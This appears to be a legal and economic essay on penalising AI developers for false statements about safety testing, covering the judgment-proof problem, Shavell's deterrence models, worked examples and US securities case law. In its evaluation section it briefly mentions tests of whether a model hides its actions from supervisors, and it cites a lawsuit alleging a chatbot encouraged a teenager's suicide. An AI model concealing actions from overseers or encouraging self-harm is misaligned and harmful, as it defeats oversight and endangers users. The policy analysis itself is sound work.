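# Penalties for false statements about AI safety testing, before any harm occurs

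## Damages after a disaster and penalties for a false statement

Misstatement liability is legal responsibility for a false or misleading statement, whether or not harm follows. Regulators have long used it against companies that deceive investors or customers, and it could also apply to what AI developers publish about how they tested their models for danger. It is appealing there because the usual legal response to danger, a lawsuit for damages after somebody gets hurt, deters poorly when the harm could cost more than the responsible company owns. A regulator can in principle seek a penalty for a false statement as soon as the developer publishes it, without waiting for an accident.

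So far there is little case law on statements of this kind. The best-known enforcement actions over corporate claims about AI concern "AI washing", which means overstating what a company's AI is, does or achieves. They depended on whether a company used AI or how well the product worked. For example, the SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, announced settlements with two investment advisers that it found had advertised uses of AI that did not exist. Neither firm had claimed to test a model for catastrophic risk. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, is much more relevant here because it alleges that the company misled the public with assurances of controlled and monitored testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab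 has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### The tests and where their results appear

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, in order to judge whether it is dangerous. For example, testers might check whether a model can help an amateur culture a pathogen, or whether it hides its actions from the people supervising it.

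Safety testing often goes in stages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rules, which begin with preliminary evaluations. If those cannot rule out a hazardous ability, the developer promises deeper ones, in which its staff try to draw the ability out by refining the prompts, training the model further and letting it use software tools. They do this because a model that refuses a task, or does it badly at first, may still be capable of it. A developer can therefore say "we tested the model" after an afternoon of typing questions or after weeks of trying to draw out a hazardous ability.

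Developers run many of these tests on their own models. Outside evaluators, such as the British government's AI Security Institute, also test models or check the developers' tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that leading companies increasingly rely on outsiders to assess dangerous abilities before release, but often give them limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The paper proposes a scale for describing these arrangements. At the lowest level, the evaluator has "black-box" access, which roughly means sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, and learns almost nothing else about it. At the highest level, the evaluator can examine the model's inner workings and gets comprehensive information. A developer that writes "independent experts evaluated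 our model" could mean either. Some outsiders assess the company more than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers third-party assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices.

Developers make most of their public claims in two kinds of document. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's tests and their results. A safety framework sets out which tests a developer runs and what it does about the results, for instance that it will not release a model above some threshold of ability without added safeguards. Because a system card reports past events and a framework contains promises, they can be false in different ways. Some promises are also much firmer than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 25% for outside vetting of its test protocols, partly because the developer committed to seek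 outside input only "as deemed appropriate".

The same claims also appear in documents for investors, sales pages for business customers and filings with governments. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state statutes on advanced AI, require developers to disclose their protocols and precautions against misuse of dangerous model abilities, as Ramakrishnan (2026) notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Who receives a claim affects which laws apply. Securities law protects investors and consumer-protection law protects customers, while the newer AI statutes cover the disclosures they require. A single statement about a test may fall under several of these laws or none.

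### One missing test, two kinds of law

A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in assets releases a model in March. The system card says the model passed a test of whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but nobody ran the test on this model. The reported result came from the previous model's card.

In March nobody can win damages over this false statement, because nobody has lost anything. Perhaps nobody ever will, either because the model is harmless or because nobody uses it to cause harm. The developer that skipped the test would then pay no damages, the same as a careful rival.

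If somebody uses the model two years later to make a pathogen, and the outbreak costs $1 trillion, the victims can sue, most likely for negligence. Negligence is the branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The victims would have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the outbreak. To prove causation, they would have to establish three points, and failing on any one would defeat the claim. They would have to show that the test would have revealed the ability if anyone had run it, that the developer would then have held the model back or fitted safeguards that worked, and that the attacker could not have succeeded anyway with a textbook or a competitor's model.

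The false statement in the system card matters little in the victims' lawsuit. They are suing over the outbreak, and hardly any of them will have read the statement. It may still help to show that the developer was careless.

Damages suits already treat testing this way. Ramakrishnan describes a suit against OpenAI by the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allegedly with encouragement from OpenAI's chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. A court may reject these allegations, but the quality of the testing became an issue in the lawsuit only after Raine had died.

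A regulator who learned about the missing test could start a case in March. It would have to show that the statement was false or misleading, which is easy here because the card reports a test that did not happen. It would also have to show that the statement was material, meaning that it matters to the decision of a reasonable investor or customer. A hospital group choosing a model, or a pension fund buying shares, might well care whether anyone ran the weapons test. The developer's lawyers would answer that customers choose models on price and performance and skip the safety tables, and that argument has some merit.

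The regulator may also have to prove fault, and how much depends on the statute. Suppose the developer repeated the claim in a document for investors. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that some of the main federal provisions on securities fraud, including Rule 10b-5, require the SEC to prove scienter, while two others do not. Scienter means intent to deceive or, in most US courts, recklessness about the truth. If a manager knew that the line in the table was out of date and left it in, the SEC could consider all of these provisions. If an analyst pasted it in by mistake and nobody checked, only the two that don't require scienter would be likely to help.

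At no point does the regulator have to show that the model hurt anyone.

### Why damages stop working

A defendant is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), whose economic model is the standard account, uses the term for any shortfall, so a company with billions of dollars can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. The imagined developer is judgment-proof because its victims lost $1 trillion and can collect at most $50 billion, or 5% of their losses, before lawyers and other creditors are paid.

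Damages that can't fully compensate victims also fail to deter the developer from skipping the test beforehand. Suppose the test and the repairs it would prompt cost $2 billion and lower the chance of the outbreak by one percentage point. Since the outbreak would do $1 trillion of harm, the test reduces society's expected loss by $10 billion, well above its cost. But the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so the test reduces its own expected loss by only $500 million. If it cares only about money, and would have to pay for the outbreak whether or not it had been careful, it skips the test.

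If a disaster would already bankrupt a company, the company loses nothing more when the disaster is larger. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets below $1 trillion that can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, where the developer pays for the harm regardless of fault, it has no financial reason to prefer the safer release, because either disaster would take everything it has. He points out that negligence does somewhat better. A developer that can convince a jury it took reasonable care owes nothing, so it has a reason to spend some money on precautions. The strength of that incentive depends on how well the jury can tell a serious testing programme from a perfunctory one.

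Damages from a disaster could exceed what an AI developer can pay. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) cites Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. He thinks no AI company is likely to be able to cover damages on that scale alone. This may be too pessimistic for Katrina, since the biggest American technology companies are together spending more than $700 billion on AI this year, and one of them could probably survive a bill of that size. A smaller developer probably could not, and nobody could pay for a pandemic. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. The very worst disasters would also leave no working court to hear the claim.

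Most proposed remedies for a developer's inability to pay damages try to find more money or to control the risky conduct directly. Shavell discusses compulsory insurance and direct safety regulation, among others. Friedman would make the other AI companies pay whatever the responsible one cannot. Misstatement liability penalizes the false statement itself, and a legislature can set the penalty at an amount the developer can pay. It does not cover the trillion dollars in damages from a disaster.

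### Who can bring the case

Governments have much of this advantage. In public enforcement, an agency such as the SEC or a state attorney general brings the case. It may ask for a civil penalty, which is a fine paid to the state and not based on anyone's loss, or for disgorgement, an order to give up profits made through the violation. It may also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the violation. In private enforcement, the investors or customers who believed the statement bring their own lawsuits, usually for compensation.

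American courts have explained the difference by the purpose of each kind of suit. A private plaintiff seeks compensation, so she has to show that she was injured and that the defendant caused the injury. Judge Jed Rakoff, writing for a federal appeals court in a case about people who had assisted a fraud, held that the government need not prove injury because "the purpose of such actions is deterrence, not compensation" (quoted in vLex's *String Of Recent Circuit Court Opinions Impact SEC Enforcement Program*). In *SEC v. Rana Research*, a 1993 decision available from Justia, another appeals court held that the SEC can get an injunction under Rule 10b-5 without proving that anyone relied on the false statement.

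Appeals courts had disagreed about whether the SEC must prove that investors lost money before it can obtain disgorgement. On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Sripetch v. SEC* that the SEC does not have to (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). If the imagined developer raised money on the strength of the false card, the SEC could therefore seek disgorgement of its gains even if every investor were still in profit.

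A private suit over the same card would usually have to wait for a loss, though the loss could be financial rather than an outbreak. If a newspaper revealed in June that nobody had run the test, and the share price fell by a fifth, shareholders could sue over that loss even though the model had harmed no one. If the false statement stayed secret, they would have no such loss. The people with the most to fear from an engineered pathogen mostly own no shares in the developer and have bought nothing from it. They rarely have a misstatement claim of their own, so they depend on a public official to bring one.

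### Avoided, or moved elsewhere?

Punishing the false statement may avoid the problem that makes damages ineffective, or it may only move that problem elsewhere. The argument that it avoids the problem is that the company faces the penalty while it is still solvent, for an amount it can pay, whether or not a disaster occurs.

A missing test is harder to notice than an outbreak. Before any accident, a false statement about testing will probably come to light only if an employee talks, an outside evaluator has enough access to notice it, or an official demands the records. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI labs reveal so little about their testing that it is hard to verify their safety claims, or to establish liability once harm has occurred. A developer that expects nobody to check has as little reason to fear a fine as it would have to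 fear the last $950 billion of a damages award it could not pay. Even if the regulator does find out, a company may treat a fine it can easily afford as a cost of doing business.

The developer broke the law by writing that the model had passed. If it had left that line out of the table, the model would have been just as dangerous and untested, but in many settings there would have been no false statement to punish. Better detection and larger fines would not solve this problem. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of damages to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A penalty that applies only to developers who make claims could likewise encourage them to claim less, unless a statute such as SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires them to disclose.

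## The economics of punishing the statement instead of the harm

A penalty for false claims about testing can lead a developer either to run the test or to skip it and admit that. Admitting it is more honest but leaves the model as dangerous as before. The developer's choice depends mostly on what the test costs, how likely a lie is to be discovered and how much business an admission would lose. The theory behind this owes much to Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Since the 1980s, he has studied when the law should punish people for causing harm and when it should punish them for conduct that might cause it.

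### How limited assets reduce care

In Shavell's 1986 model of the judgment-proof problem, a party that could cause an accident chooses how much to spend on preventing it. Because the party can't lose more than it owns, it weighs that spending against only min(A, H), the smaller of its assets, A, and the harm from the accident, H.

A party that can't pay for all the harm it could cause has less reason to take care. Ideally, it would keep spending on care until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. Under strict liability, a party that cares only about its expected costs stops when another dollar would reduce its own expected payments by less than a dollar. If it has $10 billion and could do $100 billion of harm, it stops while another dollar would still prevent about ten dollars of expected harm. A party with few enough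 assets takes no care at all.

Insurance doesn't easily fix this. If the same firm bought full cover, nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne, so it has little reason to buy any. A government could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to improve incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken them when insurers can't. An insurer of an AI developer would probably learn about safety evaluations partly from the developer, so this remedy would also depend on honest statements about testing. A government could instead let only firms with large assets do dangerous things, but that would shut out some small firms that could have paid for the average harm they cause, though not for the worst case.

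### Punishing conduct before any harm

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a law journal in 1984) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply beforehand. Rules look better when whoever causes the harm couldn't pay for it or would probably escape a lawsuit. Lawsuits look better when private parties know more than the government about how dangerous their conduct is. Lawsuits also tend to cost less to run, because most risky conduct never leads to an accident.

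For advanced AI these considerations conflict. A developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and the victims of an engineered pathogen may never learn which model, if any, the attacker used. But developers usually know much more about their own models than a regulator does, so a regulator that had to decide which tests each model needed could easily choose badly.

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) sets out a broader scheme that sorts legal methods by the type of sanction, the stage at which the law acts and who enforces it. Harm-based sanctions apply only after harm occurs, while act-based sanctions apply to the conduct itself. An act-based sanction can be far smaller and still deter. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003), a later chapter that follows the 1993 article's outline, explains why with the example of a person who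 can gain 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A sanction imposed only after harm occurs deters him only if he has at least 500 to lose, because a 10% chance of losing 500 equals the gain. A certain fine of 100 for the act deters him as long as he has 50.

The difference grows as the harm becomes less likely, which is why act-based sanctions look attractive for rare disasters. Shavell writes that a firm will install fire extinguishers that cost $1,000 if it is certain to be fined more than $1,000 for not having them, even if it could never pay for the deaths a fire might cause.

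Misstatement liability is also act-based, but it penalizes a false claim rather than a missing precaution. The firm in the extinguisher example is fined for having no extinguishers. Under misstatement liability, it would be penalized for putting up a sign claiming to have them, and it could avoid the penalty by taking down the sign.

The advantage of punishing only false statements is that the government needs to know less. To set the right fine for a missing precaution, it has to know how much danger the precaution removes. Shavell gives the example of an exposed live wire. If officials don't know how likely anyone is to step on the wire, they can't tell how large the fine for leaving it exposed should be. A regulator can check a system card for false statements by comparing it with what the developer's staff did. It doesn't have to decide whether the test was worth running, but this also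 means a developer can truthfully report a useless test and pay no fine.

Act-based sanctions have costs too. The sanctions are smaller but fall on more people, as Garoupa and Obidzinski point out in *The Scope of Punishment*, and somebody has to check conduct that never hurts anyone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that it is cheaper to check whether people met a standard only after harm occurs. For everyday accidents, he guesses that courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases if the law punished all dangerous conduct instead of just the conduct that hurt somebody. This objection is weaker for advanced AI, since only a few companies build the most capable models and they publish a manageable number of system cards. Comparing each card with the developer's internal records would still take skilled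 people and legal access.

A party can escape a sanction because it can't pay or because nobody catches it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate these two problems in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, where earlier writers had often treated them as one. The distinction matters here because a larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, at least until it exceeds what the party owns, but it can't make up for a lack of assets.

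### Three choices for a developer

A developer facing an expensive safety evaluation can run it and report the result, skip it and claim to have run it, or skip it and say so. A simple model shows how a penalty affects this choice. Suppose the developer cares only about its expected costs, and that it would have to pay for a catastrophe however careful it had been. Suppose also that customers believe a false claim until somebody exposes it. The model uses these quantities:

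- c is the cost of testing, including the repairs that the test would prompt.
- p₀ is the probability of the catastrophe if the developer skips the test, and p₁ is the probability if it runs the test.
- m is min(A, H), the most that the developer could lose in damages.
- q is the probability that a false claim comes to light and leads to a penalty, and S is the size of that penalty.
- D is the profit that the developer loses if it admits that it didn't test.

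Each choice then has an expected cost:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Test and report | c + p₁m |
| Skip the test and claim to have run it | p₀m + qS |
| Skip the test and say so | p₀m + D |

The developer picks the cheapest. It tests only if

c ≤ (p₀ − p₁)m + min(qS, D).

The term (p₀ − p₁)m is how much testing reduces the developer's expected damages. The term min(qS, D) is the extra cost of lying or of admitting, whichever is lower. Because the developer can choose between them, raising the penalty strengthens its incentive to test only until the expected penalty, qS, reaches the extra cost of admitting, D.

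Damages and penalties add up in this formula, so the penalty only has to cover what damages don't. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* similarly concludes that lawsuits and safety rules can each fall short alone, and that it is generally better to use both.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities. A developer has assets of $10 billion, and its model could cause $100 billion of harm. A safety test costs $20 million and reduces the probability of that harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

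Testing costs $20 million and removes a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $100 billion, so it saves society $50 million in expected harm. But the developer can lose only $10 billion, so testing saves it only $5 million in expected damages. That is $15 million less than testing costs, so the developer has no financial reason to test.

The expected penalty for lying (qS) and the business lost by admitting (D) must therefore each reach $15 million. If a false claim has a one-in-four chance of being penalized, the penalty must be at least $60 million, rising to at least $1.5 billion if the chance is one in a hundred.

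The next table gives the developer's expected costs, in millions of dollars, for several penalties and two values of D. The probability of detection is one in four throughout.

| Penalty | Business lost by admitting | Cost of testing | Cost of lying | Cost of admitting | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 40 | Lies |
| 80 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 40 | Tests |
| 20 | 8 | 25 | 15 | 18 | Lies |
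| 80 | 8 | 25 | 30 | 18 | Admits it didn't test |
| 800 | 8 | 25 | 210 | 18 | Admits it didn't test |

If admitting that it skipped the test would cost the developer $8 million in business, no penalty for lying will make it test. Any penalty above $32 million, however large, will stop it from lying, but it will still skip the test and admit it. The developer might do even better by saying nothing, if customers mind silence less than an admission.

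An honest admission still has some value, because customers could go elsewhere or officials could ask for the test. But there is no reason to expect D to match the danger, because D depends on what customers would pay to avoid an untested model, and customers mostly care about risks to themselves. A bank that buys a chatbot for its call centre would suffer very little of the harm from a pandemic. In the example, D would have to be $15 million because of a catastrophe that would mainly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer.

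One way to close this gap is to fine developers for skipping the test as well as for lying about it. A guaranteed $7 million fine for an admitted skip, on top of the $8 million in lost business, would raise the total cost of skipping the test openly to $25 million, the same as testing. Like the fine for missing fire extinguishers, this has the drawback that somebody in government must decide what to require.

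When D is large enough, though, limited assets are much less of an obstacle to the penalty than to damages. Damages alone would make testing worthwhile only if the developer had at least $40 billion to lose, since a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $40 billion has an expected cost of $20 million. An $80 million penalty has the same expected cost if a false statement is detected one time in four, so it would work against a developer with only about $80 million to lose. For the $10 billion developer, limited assets start to matter only if the chance of detection falls below roughly 1 in 670, where the necessary penalty would exceed everything it owns.

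A regulator also wouldn't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to set the penalty. It could divide the cost of the test by the probability of detection. The resulting penalty, $80 million here, makes lying at least as expensive as testing, whatever the size of the harm. This also works on a developer that underestimates its model's risk. If the developer believes the risk is a tenth of the true figure, its expected saving in damages from testing falls from $5 million to $500,000, and the necessary penalty rises only from $60 million to $78 million. Officials would still have to guess how often they catch false claims, which is hard because nobody counts the ones they miss.

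The model leaves out the customers a developer would lose if it were caught lying, which would allow a somewhat smaller penalty. It also assumes strict liability, though victims would usually have to prove negligence. If a court could reliably tell that the developer had tested and would excuse it for that reason, testing would save it the whole $10 million in expected damages instead of half. Testing would then cost only $10 million more than it saved, and a penalty of $40 million would be enough. Under this negligence rule, damages alone would be enough to make a developer with $20 billion test, half of what it would need under strict liability. Shavell's 1986 paper proves more generally that a negligence rule can produce proper care even from a party whose assets are smaller than the harm.

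### Which developers cannot pay

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on both the developer's resources and the size of the harm. In November 2026 OpenAI reportedly raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Its rival Anthropic was reportedly planning to go public at $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion, and perhaps $1.5 trillion or more (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

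Companies of this size could pay for a $1 billion harm, which is less than 0.1% of their value. Ordinary damages should therefore give them roughly the right incentive, as long as the victims can prove their case. A start-up worth $200 million could pay at most a fifth of the damages.

A harm of $100 billion is 8% of OpenAI's reported valuation. On paper the company could pay this too, and in the worked example it would run the test even with no penalty for lying. But a valuation is an estimate of what the shares are worth, and the company can't hand that amount to victims. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. To pay $100 billion, it would probably have to borrow or sell new shares just after causing a disaster.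 It raised $122 billion in March, but Asianet Newsable puts the November round, which didn't follow a disaster, at $15 billion, half of what OpenAI had first sought.

Still, damages would be enough in the example as long as $40 billion of the company's value, about 3% of the reported valuation, survived the disaster. That seems plausible after a single terrible accident, but less so if the accident led governments to shut the company down. It is hard to say whether the largest developers are judgment-proof at $100 billion, but a developer worth $10 billion clearly is.

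No developer could pay in full for harm above roughly a trillion dollars. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, about 13 times OpenAI's valuation. Even if victims could collect that entire valuation, it would cover less than 8% of the harm. A developer that belongs to a larger group may have even less at stake, because victims usually can't collect from the parent company unless a court holds it liable too.

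The argument that false statements should be penalized because developers can't pay damages is strongest for small developers and the very largest disasters. A rich developer could pay for a $1 billion harm, but a misstatement penalty may still be useful because victims often can't prove who hurt them.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a different solution: keep harm-based liability, but make developers pay for catastrophic risk when something smaller goes wrong. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He would therefore use punitive damages (damages beyond what the victim lost) when a developer caused a harm it could pay for but had risked a much worse one.

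Suppose the developer in the worked example also risks smaller incidents that point to the same danger, such as somebody using the model to make a toxin that injures a few people before the police find him. Say the chance of such a near miss is 1 in 50 without the test and 1 in 100 with it. These figures are invented too.

The catastrophe would do $90 billion more harm than the developer can pay for. At odds of 1 in 1,000, this unpaid harm has an expected value of $90 million. A court could charge the developer for it by awarding $4.5 billion in punitive damages after each near miss, because a 1-in-50 chance of paying $4.5 billion also comes to $90 million. Testing would halve the expected punitive damages, saving the developer $45 million. With the $5 million it would save in ordinary damages, the developer would now gain $50 million from testing, the same as society.

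Punitive damages have a big advantage over misstatement liability. A developer that skipped a safety test would face them whether it had lied about skipping the test, admitted it or said nothing, so it couldn't avoid them by making fewer claims.

But the scheme works only if near misses are fairly common. If they were only twice as likely as the catastrophe, the award would have to be $45 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. If the first serious accident were the catastrophe, no court would have had a chance to award anything. A court would also have to estimate from one much smaller accident how likely a disaster had been and how bad it would have been, and reasonable experts could disagree by a factor of a hundred.

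Weil also acknowledges that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate small accidents without doing much about catastrophic risk. A developer might block the clumsy requests that lead to minor injuries and ignore the rare expert who could do far worse. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk. This limit seems sensible, but a court would need good evidence about the model to apply it, and much of that evidence would come from the developer's own tests. His scheme would therefore work better if developers told the truth about those tests.

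It would also require a change in the law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) says American law currently requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He would replace negligence with strict liability. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) says that by February 2026 the framework also included compulsory insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous abilities.

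*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) defends its title's claim against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Misstatement liability doesn't do this, because it penalises developers for deceiving people about the risk, and an honest developer can go on imposing it. One advantage of misstatement liability is that some of the laws already exist.

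### When a fine is not enough

Economists usually recommend fines before imprisonment, because a fine mostly transfers wealth, whereas a prison uses up resources. Shavell would turn to imprisonment only after fines had exhausted the offender's wealth. Fines for a false claim about testing would fall far short of that for most developers. The $10 billion developer could pay a $60 million penalty without much trouble.

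If the chance of detection is one in four, a start-up with $5 million can expect to lose at most $1.25 million from a fine, which is far too little to make it run a $20 million test. A small outside evaluator that signed a false report might be in a similar position. The threat of prison for anyone who knowingly signs a false statement could work where a fine on the company would not. It could also matter at a rich company, if the executive who approves the false statement earns a bonus from the launch and expects the shareholders to pay the fine. But honest staff might refuse to sign anything about a difficult test if they weren't sure of the result.

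The law can also prevent the conduct instead of punishing it. Shavell suggests that a court order may be the best way to control a firm that could do great harm but has few assets, because the threat of a fine wouldn't deter it much. For an untested model, the court would forbid release until somebody had run the test. An order to stop making the false claim would do much less, since the developer could delete the sentence from the system card and release the model anyway.

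## Which statements about a safety test count as false

Whether a regulator can punish a claim about testing depends a lot on how the developer words it. "We tested this model for biological risks" describes something that either happened or didn't. "We believe the risk is low" can be wrong without being a lie, and nobody could prove that "safety comes first" is true or false. The table below sorts developers' statements about their tests into seven kinds, with invented examples.

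| Kind of statement | Invented example | When it may count as false |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | "We tested the model for help with biological weapons." | Nobody ran the test, or somebody ran it on a different model |
| Result | "The model answered 12% of the questions correctly." | The records show another figure |
| Coverage or independence | "Outside experts tested every major risk." | The testers were employees, or they skipped a major risk |
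| Conditions | "Testers used a version without safeguards." | The safeguards were on |
| Conclusion | "We believe the risk is low." | The developer doesn't believe it, or lacks the evidence a reader would assume it has |
| Promise | "We will not release a model above this threshold." | The developer never meant to keep it |
| Slogan | "Safety comes first." | Almost never |

A true statement can also mislead because of what the developer leaves out, and much of the law deals with that problem.

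### Materiality

A false statement is usually punishable only if it is material. For statements to investors, the standard comes from two Supreme Court decisions. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), courts consider how significant the fact would be to a reasonable investor. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a reasonable investor must think that the fact "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), Judge José Cabranes quoted that phrase when his federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case about a health insurer's assurances that it took the law seriously.

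This standard excuses small errors. If a system card reports that testers asked 500 questions when they asked 480, no sensible investor would change her mind about the shares. The standard also requires a court to consider the statement together with everything else the developer has disclosed. "Experts tested the model" may not be misleading if the next sentence explains that they tested an earlier version. The same explanation in a footnote 190 pages later would probably help the developer less.

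The same false statement can be material at one company and not at another. A failed weapons test could put a start-up out of business if its only product is a biology assistant. Investors in a company that earns most of its money from advertising might not care about one test of one model, unless the result would have delayed a big release or led the government to intervene.

### Facts and half-truths

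Claims that a test took place or had a certain result are the easiest to judge. In *Eastman Chemical Company v. PlastiPure, Incorporated* (2014), Judge Jennifer Elrod used a definition from earlier advertising cases, in which a statement of fact is a "specific and measurable claim" that can be proved false. A claim that a test produced a score of 12% fits this definition.

Many claims about who ran a test and how can be proven true or false if they contain enough detail. Suppose a developer says that three independent experts tested a version of its model without safeguards. A court can find out whether three outsiders took part and whether they had that version. The word "independent" is harder to judge. If the developer paid the experts and could veto what they published, some readers would still call them independent and others wouldn't.

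A developer can also mislead people without writing anything false. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, whereas a pure omission is silence that doesn't make any statement misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) depended on this difference. Macquarie owned a business that stored a type of fuel oil with about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would limit the sulfur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020, and Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its offering documents. When Macquarie announced in 2018 that customers had contracted for less storage, its share price fell 41%.

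An investor sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that another SEC rule had required Macquarie to disclose the problem. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a company's failure to disclose required information can't support a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b) unless the omission makes a statement the company made misleading.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help with biological weapons, gets an alarming result and publishes a system card that never mentions biology. If the omission doesn't make anything in the card misleading, investors can't sue under that part of the rule. But if the card includes the sentence "our tests for dangerous abilities found nothing of concern", the omission makes that sentence a half-truth.

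Companies can still be liable for some omissions after *Macquarie*. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules. Section 11 of the Securities Act also expressly covers a failure to state required facts in a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells securities to the public. Where no law requires disclosure, though, a developer takes less legal risk by leaving out a subject entirely than by describing only part of it.

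### Conclusions

"We believe the risk is low" is an opinion, and the leading case on opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later accused the company of taking kickbacks from those manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued under Section 11.

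The Court held that an honest opinion doesn't become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who states that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor released a sharper one last month, her statement is false, even if she didn't know. If she had said "I believe" first, her statement would be true, because she did believe it.

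A statement that begins with "I believe" still counts as false if the speaker doesn't hold the belief. Any false factual claim made to support the belief also counts. For example, the sentence "we believe the risk is low because outside experts found no problems" in a system card contains a false statement if no outside expert examined the model.

An honest opinion can still mislead readers about the evidence for it. If a company writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, an investor may have cause to complain, because investors expect such an opinion to rest on some real inquiry and to fit what the company knows. But the company needn't report every doubt. The Court imagined a junior lawyer who questions a practice that six senior colleagues have approved, and thought that omitting his doubts would not make the opinion misleading.

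If a developer writes "we believe the model poses little biological risk" without having tested it, the statement would count as false, at least if a reasonable reader would assume that the developer had tested it. The statement would also count as false if the developer's head of biological testing had concluded the opposite. If one tester out of seven disagreed, the developer could probably leave that out. A more detailed opinion implies more work behind it, so "we believe the model improves an amateur's chances by less than 2%" suggests that somebody measured the effect.

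Developers also know far more about their models than readers do. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that courts applying the common law (law made by judges rather than legislatures) are especially willing to find implied facts in an opinion when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks.

Under a footnote in *Omnicare*, Section 11 would not punish a manager who writes "we believe the risk is low" while privately thinking it is high, if the risk really is low. The Court reasoned that an accidentally correct opinion is unlikely to hurt anyone. Before an accident, a regulator may have no way to show that the risk of a catastrophe was high, so it would do better to argue that the developer ran no serious test or hid a bad result. It could prove either from the developer's records without knowing the true risk.

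*Omnicare* interprets only Section 11, which requires no proof of intent to deceive. Courts applying other laws could use its reasoning about what an opinion implies, because the justices drew on older common-law rules, but some of those other laws also require proof of fault.

### Promises and slogans

A safety framework consists largely of promises, and breaking one doesn't prove that it was false when the developer made it. The developer may have meant to hold back dangerous models, then changed its mind when a rival released one. American courts generally treat a promise as a statement of what the speaker intends at the time. A promise made with no intention of keeping it can therefore be fraudulent because, like an insincere opinion, it misrepresents the speaker's state of mind.

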